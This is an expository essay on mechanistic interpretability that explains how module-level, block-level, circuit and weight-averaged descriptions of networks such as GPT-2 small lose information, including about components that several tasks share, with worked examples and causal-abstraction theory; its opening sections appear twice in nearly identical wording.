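# What module-level, block-level and weight-averaged descriptions of trained neural networks leave out

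## Modules, averages and blocks as descriptions of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so nobody knows in advance how the trained network gets from an input to an output. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by studying the network's internal computation.

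Even a small language model has tens of millions of weights, so researchers almost never describe each weight individually. Instead, they describe groups of units, whole layers or other built-in blocks, or averages. These descriptions have fewer parts or numbers than the network itself, so they all lose information. The discussion below covers what they lose, and in particular whether they hide parts of a network that several tasks share.

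### One small transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because many interpretability experiments use it. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token.

A unit is one of the numbers the network computes along the way, and a weight sets how strongly one unit's value affects another's. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, which run one after the other. At each token position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a stored list for that token (its embedding). Every layer adds to this list twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field,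 and leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

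Attention heads move information between positions. Each of the twelve heads in a layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ takes from each position $j \le i$, then adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream at $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices. Two further matrices, for "queries" and "keys", determine the $a_{ij}$. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, passes each through a nonlinear function, and turns the results back into 768. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for values that have just passed through such a function. Here, "unit" covers neurons and all the other values.

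Each attention head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, about 197,000 in all, and each MLP block has about 4.7 million. The twelve layers together hold about 85 million weights, while a list of their heads and MLP blocks has 156 entries.

The sum makes these 156 components look more independent than they are, because each one's input contains the output of earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a stripped-down transformer of two layers, each with a single head that only multiplies by a matrix ($W^1$, then $W^2$). With $W_U$ as the matrix that produces the final scores, the whole computation expands to

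$$f(x) = xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

The last term is a route through both heads and belongs to neither. There are two heads here and four paths.

### Three kinds of summary

The first kind of description groups units, or larger parts, into modules. Researchers treat a group as one part either because its members are strongly connected to one another (a structural module) or because they do related work (a functional module). They set the boundaries using measurements of the trained network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), for instance, tests which of GPT-2's 144 attention heads pick up what earlier heads add to the residual stream, and keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links. A clustering algorithm then sorts the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers.

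One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. It also contains two of the three "name-mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The grouping alone is no evidence of whether this is one mechanism serving two behaviours or two sets of heads that happen to have many links between them.

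Researchers can also use the architecture's own blocks as the parts, whether layers, attention heads, MLP blocks or experts (parallel MLPs in a layer, of which the model activates only a few per token). The designer sets the boundaries of these blocks before training, but researchers still choose how finely to divide the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that one could split an MLP into neurons or merge a layer's heads into one part, but uses single heads and whole MLPs. This gives 156 parts for GPT-2 small. Merging the heads would give 24, and splitting the MLPs into neurons would give 37,008.

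Blocks have the advantage of being easier to agree on than clusters, but the mechanisms a network learns don't have to follow block boundaries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a model in which one attention head attends mostly to the preceding token and other heads partly do the same. Removing a single small piece of the query weights destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it strongly or moderately. A list of heads would split that piece across several entries.

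The third kind of summary is the average, and the word covers at least three different operations.

Weight averaging forms a new network from several others by setting each weight to the mean of their corresponding weights. One can run the resulting network.

Another description averages connection strengths inside a single network, such as all the weights between two modules. Elhage and colleagues proposed a closely related measure of how much one attention head builds on another, $\|W^1W^2\| / (\|W^1\|\,\|W^2\|)$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In GPT-2 small, this measure reduces the 589,824 entries of $W^1W^2$ to one number.

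The last of these averages effects over many inputs. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of parts $S$ on an input $x$ as the drop in a performance score caused by replacing the output of $S$, and its effect on a behaviour as the mean drop over the behaviour's prompts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) similarly measures the damage from interfering with heads as a difference in the mean margin in favour of the correct answer.

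Averaging over inputs can hide large effects. Suppose that removing a head lowers the right answer's score by 2 points on half the prompts and raises it by 2 points on the other half. The mean effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Barez and colleagues also list a statistic that would reveal this, the fraction of prompts on which the effect exceeds some threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 1 point, that fraction is 100% for this head.

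### Dropping parts and merging parts

The forum post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of simplification. A subset keeps some elements and drops the rest, while a quotient keeps everything but merges elements that count as equivalent. The post compares a subset to one chapter of a book, which gives part of the text exactly and leaves the rest unspecified, and a quotient to a summary, which loosely constrains the whole book without determining the wording of any sentence.

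For a network $f: X \to Y$, the post links explaining a few parts in detail with knowing $f$ exactly on some inputs $X' \subset X$, and links a high-level sketch with knowing only some coarse property of the output for all inputs. The post calls this hand-wavy, and a commenter argued for the reverse pairing, because a small part of a network is a simple filter that applies to many inputs, while a high-level model holds only within its domain of validity. I think this objection is strong enough that I would not rely much on the link to inputs. The distinction between dropping and merging does not depend on that link.

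## Modules, averages and blocks as descriptions of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so nobody knows in advance how the finished network gets from an input to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal computation.

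Even a small language model has tens of millions of weights, and researchers almost never describe each one individually. Instead, they describe the model in terms of groups of units, whole layers or other built-in blocks, or averages. All of these summaries lose information about the network, and in particular they may hide parts that several tasks share.

### One small transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because many interpretability experiments use it. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next.

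A unit is one of the numbers the network computes along the way, and a weight sets how strongly one unit's value affects another's. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, which run one after the other. At each token position it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a stored list for that token (its embedding). Every layer adds to this list twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step:

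$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream after the last layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

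Attention heads move information between positions. Each of the twelve heads in a layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ takes from each position $j \le i$. The head adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream at $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices. Two other matrices, for "queries" and "keys", determine the $a_{ij}$. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, passes each through a nonlinear function, and turns the result back into 768. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for values that have just passed through such a function. Here, "unit" covers neurons and all other values.

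Each attention head has four matrices of 768 × 64 weights, about 197,000 weights in all, and each MLP block has about 4.7 million. The twelve layers together have about 85 million weights, while a list of the heads and MLP blocks has 156 entries.

The sum makes these 156 components look more independent than they are, because each one's input contains the output of earlier ones. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a stripped-down transformer of two layers, each with a single head that only multiplies by a matrix ($W^1$, then $W^2$). With $W_U$ as the matrix that produces the final scores, the whole computation expands to

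$$f(x) = xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

The last term is a route through both heads and belongs to neither. There are two heads here and four paths.

### Three kinds of summary

A module is a group of units, or of larger parts, that researchers treat as one part because its members are strongly connected to one another (a structural module) or do related work (a functional module). Researchers draw the boundaries from measurements on the trained network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), for instance, tests which of GPT-2's 144 attention heads pick up what earlier heads add to the residual stream, and keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links. A clustering algorithm then sorts the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers.

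One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. It also contains two of the three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The community might be one mechanism serving two behaviours, or two sets of heads that happen to have many links between them, and the grouping alone is not evidence for either.

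Researchers can instead take the architecture's own blocks as the parts: a layer, an attention head, an MLP block, or an expert (one of several parallel MLPs in a layer, of which the model activates only a few per token). The designer sets these boundaries before training, but researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses single heads and whole MLPs, and notes that one could also merge a layer's heads into one part or split an MLP into neurons. In GPT-2 small, merging the heads gives 24 parts, using single heads and whole MLPs gives 156, and splitting the MLPs into neurons gives 37,008.

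Blocks have the advantage of being easier to agree on than clusters, but what a network learns need not follow block boundaries. In the model examined in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), one head puts most of its attention on the preceding token, and other heads partly do the same. Removing a single small piece of the query weights destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it strongly or moderately. A head-by-head description would split that piece across several entries.

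The remaining kind of summary is the average, which can mean at least three different operations. One is weight averaging, which creates a new network by setting each weight to the mean of the corresponding weights in several existing networks. The new network can be run like any other.

A different operation averages connection strengths inside a single network, such as all the weights between two modules. Elhage and colleagues proposed a similar measure of how much one head builds on another, $\|W^1W^2\| / (\|W^1\|\,\|W^2\|)$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In GPT-2 small, this measure pools the 589,824 entries of $W^1W^2$ into one number.

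Finally, researchers average effects over many inputs. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of parts $S$ on an input $x$ as the drop in some performance score when the output of $S$ is replaced. Its effect on a behaviour is the mean drop over that behaviour's prompts. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) similarly measures the damage from interfering with heads as a difference in the mean margin by which the correct answer wins.

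Means over inputs can be badly misleading. Suppose that removing a head lowers the right answer's score by 2 points on half the prompts and raises it by 2 points on the other half. The mean effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Barez and colleagues also list a statistic that would detect this, the fraction of prompts on which the effect reaches some threshold in either direction. With a threshold of 1 point, that fraction is 100% for this head.

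### Dropping parts and merging parts

The forum post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* distinguishes two ways to describe a network with fewer elements. A subset keeps some elements and drops the rest, while a quotient covers all of them but merges those that count as equivalent. The post compares a subset to one chapter of a book, which gives part of the text exactly and leaves the rest open, and a quotient to a summary, which loosely constrains the whole book but doesn't determine the wording of any sentence.

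For a network $f: X \to Y$, the post links explaining a few parts in detail with knowing $f$ exactly on some inputs $X' \subset X$. It links a high-level sketch with knowing only some coarse property of the output for all inputs. The post is hand-wavy by its own description, and a commenter argued for the reverse pairing, because a small part of a network is a simple filter that applies to many inputs, while a high-level model is valid only within a limited domain. That objection seems fair, so the link to inputs probably deserves little weight. The distinction between dropping and merging does not depend on it.

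Modules are quotients, because each one merges many weights into a single part. The typical subset is a circuit, which consists of some of a network's parts and connections that, researchers claim, produce a given behaviour. The best-known circuit handles repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, a model should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A "previous-token head" first adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position of C now contains information about the first B. An induction head in the next layer, working at the final B, attends to the position with the matching information and raises the score of C. In practice, most circuits both merge parts and drop them. Taking heads as the parts merges 197,000 weights into each head, and the circuit then drops most of the heads.

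Researchers test a circuit by ablation. They replace the output of one part with zero, its mean or another baseline to see what depends on that part. For example, they might set the previous-token head's output to zero and check whether the model still predicts C.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description predicts what the network does, including when someone intervenes on its parts. The induction circuit is faithful if the model still predicts C when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and stops when the circuit itself is ablated. Barez and colleagues measure these two conditions as sufficiency and necessity. If a model answers 90% of a task's prompts correctly, 81% with only the circuit intact, and 27% with the circuit ablated, then sufficiency is 81/90 = 0.9 and necessity is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7. The survey reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all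 at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give a formal theory of such "faithful simplifications" in *Causal Abstraction*.

### The case for modules

A complete list of GPT-2's 85 million weights describes the network exactly but does not explain how it works. Understanding it requires a description with fewer parts, and people have made sense of other large systems by dividing them into modules. Programmers learn which part of an operating system handles files and which handles the network, rather than studying its binary. Neuroscientists have linked language, memory and emotional responses to regions of the brain, often long before anyone could explain how those regions work.

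He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that a complete low-level description can also fail to explain behavior. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. A cash register is a simpler example, since one can know that it adds, and that it adds in decimal with carrying, without knowing anything about its wiring. The worm is an imperfect comparison because researchers can read every weight of an artificial network and rerun it with any part changed, but having all this detail has not produced understanding of those networks either.

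Modules would also have practical benefits. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* notes that they would let many researchers divide up the work and would direct them to the parts most worth studying, such as a module that reasons about human psychology. Modules might also make networks easier to control. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a training method called GRAM, which adds small groups of extra neurons to each MLP layer and uses each group when the training data come from a matching dual-use field, such as biology, so that the capability can be removed afterwards. In a test with few labelled examples, Anthropic found that this method removed capabilities better than filtering the data did.

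In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argues that understanding a network requires splitting its activity into understandable features (properties of the input that the network represents), and that modularity only makes understanding easier. He grants that modularity often determines how easy code is to follow. But while he considers a program written as one giant function difficult to understand, he finds a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables "terrifying".

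### Parts that belong to two tasks

Merging elements by an equivalence relation forms a quotient, which by definition puts each element into exactly one class. This creates the difficulty with sharing.

Suppose two tasks both depend on one attention head. If the head is assigned only to the first task's module, the summary wrongly implies that the second task would survive that module's removal. If the two modules are merged, the summary no longer distinguishes the tasks. Giving the head its own module is sensible for one head, but the number of modules could grow quickly, because ten tasks allow 1,013 different combinations of two or more tasks that might share a part. If the head is included in both modules, the modules are no longer separate parts.

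Software also has parts that several programs share, and programmers handle this well by putting the shared function in a library and recording which programs call it. The objection is therefore to listing modules separately without recording their overlap, not to modules in general. Whether sharing in trained networks is limited to a few distinct components or occurs throughout is an empirical question.

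Superposition is one reason to expect a lot of sharing. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so features overlap in the same units. For example, a layer with two units could represent five features as directions 72 degrees apart, and each unit would take part in at least four of them. The residual stream is under obvious pressure to represent features this way. Halfway through GPT-2 small, 18,432 neurons have written to its 768 dimensions, and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. Where features overlap, assigning a unit to a module also assigns every feature the unit helps represent, whether or not those features are related. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work showing that single neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have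 its own.

### Three tests for a summary

The simplest test of a summary is whether it gives the network's output for a given input, or at least the property of the output that it is meant to cover. This test is weak on its own, because a long enough table of inputs and outputs passes it without describing anything inside the network.

A harder test is whether the summary predicts the effects of interventions. If it assigns a role to a part, ablating that part should do the damage that the role implies, and ablating parts outside the circuit or module should do little. The results depend on the choice of baseline. Averaging also matters, because a prediction can hold for the mean over prompts and fail on most of them.

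The remaining test is whether the summary shows which parts are shared between tasks. A summary can pass the other two tests and fail this one. Researchers usually find a circuit on prompts for a single task and check it on more prompts of the same kind, without testing a second task. A measure of specificity, the degree to which removing a task's circuit harms that task more than others, would help. Barez and colleagues compute it by dividing the absolute effect on the target task by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and a set of control tasks. With one control task, a circuit that harms only its own task scores 1, and a circuit that harms both equally scores 0.5. The score depends on which control tasks the researchers choose.

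## What each kind of summary must leave out, shown mathematically

A network small enough to check by hand shows what each kind of summary loses. Three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, feed two outputs, and each output answers a different task:

$$y_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + h_3$$

Four connections have weight 1. The two missing ones, from $h_1$ to $y_2$ and from $h_3$ to $y_1$, have weight 0. Both tasks depend on $h_2$.

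Suppose a researcher wants one module for each task. Then $h_1$ belongs with $y_1$ and $h_3$ with $y_2$, but $h_2$ could go with either, and the module boundary will cut its connection to the other output. Any grouping that separates the two outputs must cut at least one of $h_2$'s connections, because the network forms a chain, $h_1 - y_1 - h_2 - y_2 - h_3$, in which $y_1$ and $y_2$ are linked only through $h_2$.

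If $h_2$ is in the first module, a summary that lists the two modules as independent parts implies that $y_2 = h_3$, which is wrong by exactly $h_2$.

Treating the whole hidden layer as one block avoids the cut but still loses the sharing. The block-level description is that both outputs depend on the layer, which is also true of a network with $y_1 = 2h_1$ and $y_2 = 2h_3$, where the tasks share no unit. If every hidden unit equals 1, removing the layer lowers each output by 2 in both networks, so ablating the block does not distinguish them.

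A circuit for the first task would keep $h_1$ and $h_2$ and drop $h_3$. It would describe $y_1$ perfectly but would not show that the second task needs $h_2$ and not $h_1$.

### The error of an average

A researcher who has put $h_2$ in the first module can still record that this module influences $y_2$. One simple way is to average the weights. The weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $y_2$ are 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5, and the summary becomes

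$$\hat{y}_2 = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + h_3$$

With every hidden unit at 1, removing units has these effects:

| Units removed | True drop in $y_2$ | Drop according to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The summary describes the module as a whole correctly but misdescribes both of its members, because it makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ look equally important to the second task.

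The general error has a simple formula. Take a module of $n$ units with activities $h_i$ and weights $w_i$ to some output, and write $\bar{w}$ and $\bar{h}$ for the means. Each weight is its mean plus a deviation, $w_i = \bar{w} + (w_i - \bar{w})$, and likewise for each activity. Multiplying these out and summing over the units gives four terms. Two of them pair a mean with a deviation, and they vanish because deviations from a mean sum to zero. This leaves

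$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i = n\,\bar{w}\,\bar{h} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - \bar{w})(h_i - \bar{h})$$

Replacing every weight by the mean gives $n\bar{w}\bar{h}$, so the average leaves out exactly the last sum, which is $n$ times the covariance between weights and activities across the module's units.

As a check, let $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. The true contribution to $y_2$ is $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 0$. The averaged term is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and the covariance term is $(-0.5)(0.5) + (0.5)(-0.5) = -0.5$, so they add up to 0. With $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, the averaged term is still $0.5$, but the covariance term is $+0.5$ and the true contribution is 1.

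The average is exact on a given input only when the covariance term is zero. This happens if all the weights are equal, if all the activities are equal, or if weights and activities happen to be uncorrelated on that input. If the activities can vary freely, only equal weights make the average exact on every input. Averaging therefore works badly for a module of specialised units. Because these units are active on different inputs and connect to different outputs, their weights and activities will be positively correlated on some inputs and negatively correlated on others.

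Averaging loses even more when the weights have opposite signs. Suppose two units feed an output $y = h_1 - h_2$. The weights, 1 and −1, have a mean of zero, so the summary shows no connection, although $y$ is 1 when only $h_1$ is active and −1 when only $h_2$ is. The covariance term is then the entire output. Averaging absolute values would reveal the connection, but it would give $y = 2$ when both units are at 1, while the true value is 0. The measure that Elhage and colleagues use for the links between heads has a similar limitation. It squares the entries, so it records the strength of a link but not its direction.

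*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a real example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this by assigning patients to different diets. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease according to the consensus the paper cites. Two diets could therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount, yet one could increase heart disease while the other reduced it.

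The summary is still inexact if we average the outputs as well as the hidden units. The total output in the first example is $y_1 + y_2 = h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, so with all the units at 1, removing $h_2$ lowers the total by 2, while removing $h_1$ or $h_3$ lowers it by 1. A summary based only on the mean hidden activity predicts a drop of 4/3 whichever unit is removed. It could be exact for all inputs only if every unit's outgoing weights had the same sum, but here the sums differ because $h_2$ contributes to both tasks.

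### Summarising before or after an intervention

The theory of causal abstraction states in general terms when a coarse description agrees with a detailed one. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it, and then summarise the resulting state. Alternatively, the researcher can translate the intervention into the terms of the summary and run the summary instead. The two routes must give the same result. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, who build on the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, the condition is

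$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbb{I}})) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(\mathbb{I})})$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the summary, and $\mathbb{I}$ is an intervention on the network. "Solve" means running the model to obtain the values of all its variables. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the summary, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

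We can now apply this to the averaged module. The summary keeps only the mean $m = (h_1 + h_2)/2$, so $y_1 = 2m$ and $\hat{y}_2 = m + h_3$. We hold $h_3$ at 0. Setting $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ in the network gives $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$. In the summary, the same intervention sets $m$ to 0.5, which gives $y_1 = 1$ and $\hat{y}_2 = 0.5$. The two routes give different values for the second output, so the summary fails.

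Changing the weight would not fix this error, because no function of $m$ and $h_3$ can give the correct $y_2$ in both cases. Setting $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$ also makes $m$ equal to 0.5 and leaves $h_3$ the same, but the true $y_2$ is now 1. The summary still gives the correct first output for all values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so a researcher who tested it only on the first task would find it exact.

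An intervention on a mean is ambiguous because many different changes to the individual variables produce the same change in the mean. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes this point about averaged variables in general. Here, we could raise $m$ by 0.5 by raising $h_1$ by 1, which leaves $y_2$ unchanged. We could also raise $h_2$ by 1, which raises $y_2$ by 1, or raise $h_2$ by 11 and lower $h_1$ by 10, which raises $y_2$ by 11.

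An average can be a valid summary if researchers restrict the interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives an example that replaces individual votes with the totals for three groups. The totals are an exact summary only if nobody intervenes on a single voter, because "make voter 3 vote yes" does not correspond to a definite change in the totals. Likewise, $m$ would be a valid variable if $h_1$ and $h_2$ started equal and every intervention moved them together. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) therefore requires modellers to specify how they would carry out each high-level intervention, and notes that the error of using total cholesterol depends on which diets the modellers allow.

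Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version of the condition, for summaries that are only approximately right. It requires choosing a measure of how far apart two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. A reported faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless these choices are reported with it. For the averaged module, suppose each of the four ways of setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0 or 1 is equally likely. The mean absolute error in $y_2$ is then 0.25, the largest absolute error is 0.5, and the mean signed error is 0 because the two errors cancel.

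Not every loss of detail breaks the condition. Geiger and colleagues show that any summary built from non-overlapping groups combines three operations: dropping variables and linking their causes directly to their effects, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as one variable that still records both numbers rules out only interventions on one of them alone. The mean in the example breaks the condition because it merges values, treating the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same.

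Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a merge of values that works. Their network takes four yes/no inputs and determines whether "the first two inputs match" and "the last two inputs match" are both true or both false. In its first hidden layer, two units detect a mismatch between the first two inputs, one for each direction of mismatch, and two more do the same for the last two inputs. The summary replaces each pair of units with a single yes/no variable and drops the second hidden layer, which reduces thirteen variables to seven. The merge works because every unit in the next layer puts the same weight on both members of a pair, which is the case where the covariance formula gives no loss.

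### Several descriptions can pass

A summary that matches the network under the interventions tested may not be the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a circuit only has to reproduce the output when everything outside it is set to 0, then $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together are all perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

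Interventions on single nodes do identify the correct circuit. With $X = 1$, setting $A$ to 0 leaves the real network's output at 1, because $B$ still copies the input, whereas the circuit with $A$ alone would give 0. The circuit with $B$ alone fails for the same reason, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the network. But researchers who ablated one node at a time and looked for damage would see none and might conclude that neither node matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the opposite procedure, restoring one part at a time in a corrupted run, finds all the parts of such parallel circuits. That procedure misses parts when several of them have to work together.

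A change of coordinates creates a different kind of ambiguity, because whether two tasks share a part of the layer depends on what counts as a part. We can describe the three hidden units by the numbers $u = h_1 + h_2$, $v = h_2 + h_3$ and $w = h_3$ without losing information, since $h_2 = v - w$ and $h_1 = u - v + w$. The outputs are then $y_1 = u$ and $y_2 = v$, so in this description the tasks no longer share any part of the layer. Removing $h_2$ is still possible, but it now means changing $u$ and $v$ together.

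We sometimes have reason to prefer one set of coordinates. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are neurons, the network applies a nonlinear function to each separately, which Olah argues encourages features to line up with individual neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries, so the argument gives less support to treating those entries as the parts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the field's usual criteria. They trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

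They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a way of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. To test a match, they used interchange interventions, running the network on one input but setting some units to the values they take on another input. The network's output should change as the algorithm's would.

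The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each and 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for both. These totals probably overstate the number of really different explanations, since adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they assign different intermediate steps to the same network and both pass an interventional test.

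When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly from one task to four, with no clear change after that, but it remained far above one. They had expected the fall, reasoning that a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently. If the pattern holds elsewhere, networks trained on many tasks have fewer competing explanations.

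XOR networks are much smaller than language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

Later work has started to test this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report, in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is somewhat reassuring for clear-cut behaviours, but the test covered only alternatives within the reported group.

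*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a single task has several faithful circuits with little overlap. It argues that the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same final output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, the small remaining difference does not change the prediction. The proof shows that these circuits exist, but not that researchers' methods would find them.

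*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in practice, so the differences between rival circuits may matter. One could still take the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. That view fits less well with claims about sharing, because a circuit that leaves out a redundant part can predict one task perfectly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether another task uses the same machinery.

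### How much freedom the translation has

The translations so far have been simple, such as a mean or a sum. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation between hidden states and the algorithm's variables can instead be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, even under interchange interventions.

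The theorem also assumes that there are countably many inputs, as there are for text. Different inputs must lead to different hidden states in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have a hidden state that leads to it. The units must also be divisible into groups whose order matches the steps of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold at least approximately for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

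The result is possible because different inputs are assumed to produce different hidden states. A flexible enough translation function can therefore recover the input from its hidden state, compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for, and convert the answer back into a hidden state that leads to the required output. The translation then performs the computation attributed to the network.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random, untrained weights. It also matched the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, although less accurately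 than before training.

The natural reply is to restrict the translations. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem no longer applies if only linear translations are allowed. For the 410-million-parameter model, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. Philosophers reached a similar position decades earlier. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that early theories counted a physical system as implementing a computation if any suitable mapping existed between the two, until "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was far too lenient.

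Restricting the translation makes the result depend on an assumption about how networks store information. A linear search will miss anything a network represents nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report nonlinear representations. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, which is the dilemma in their title.

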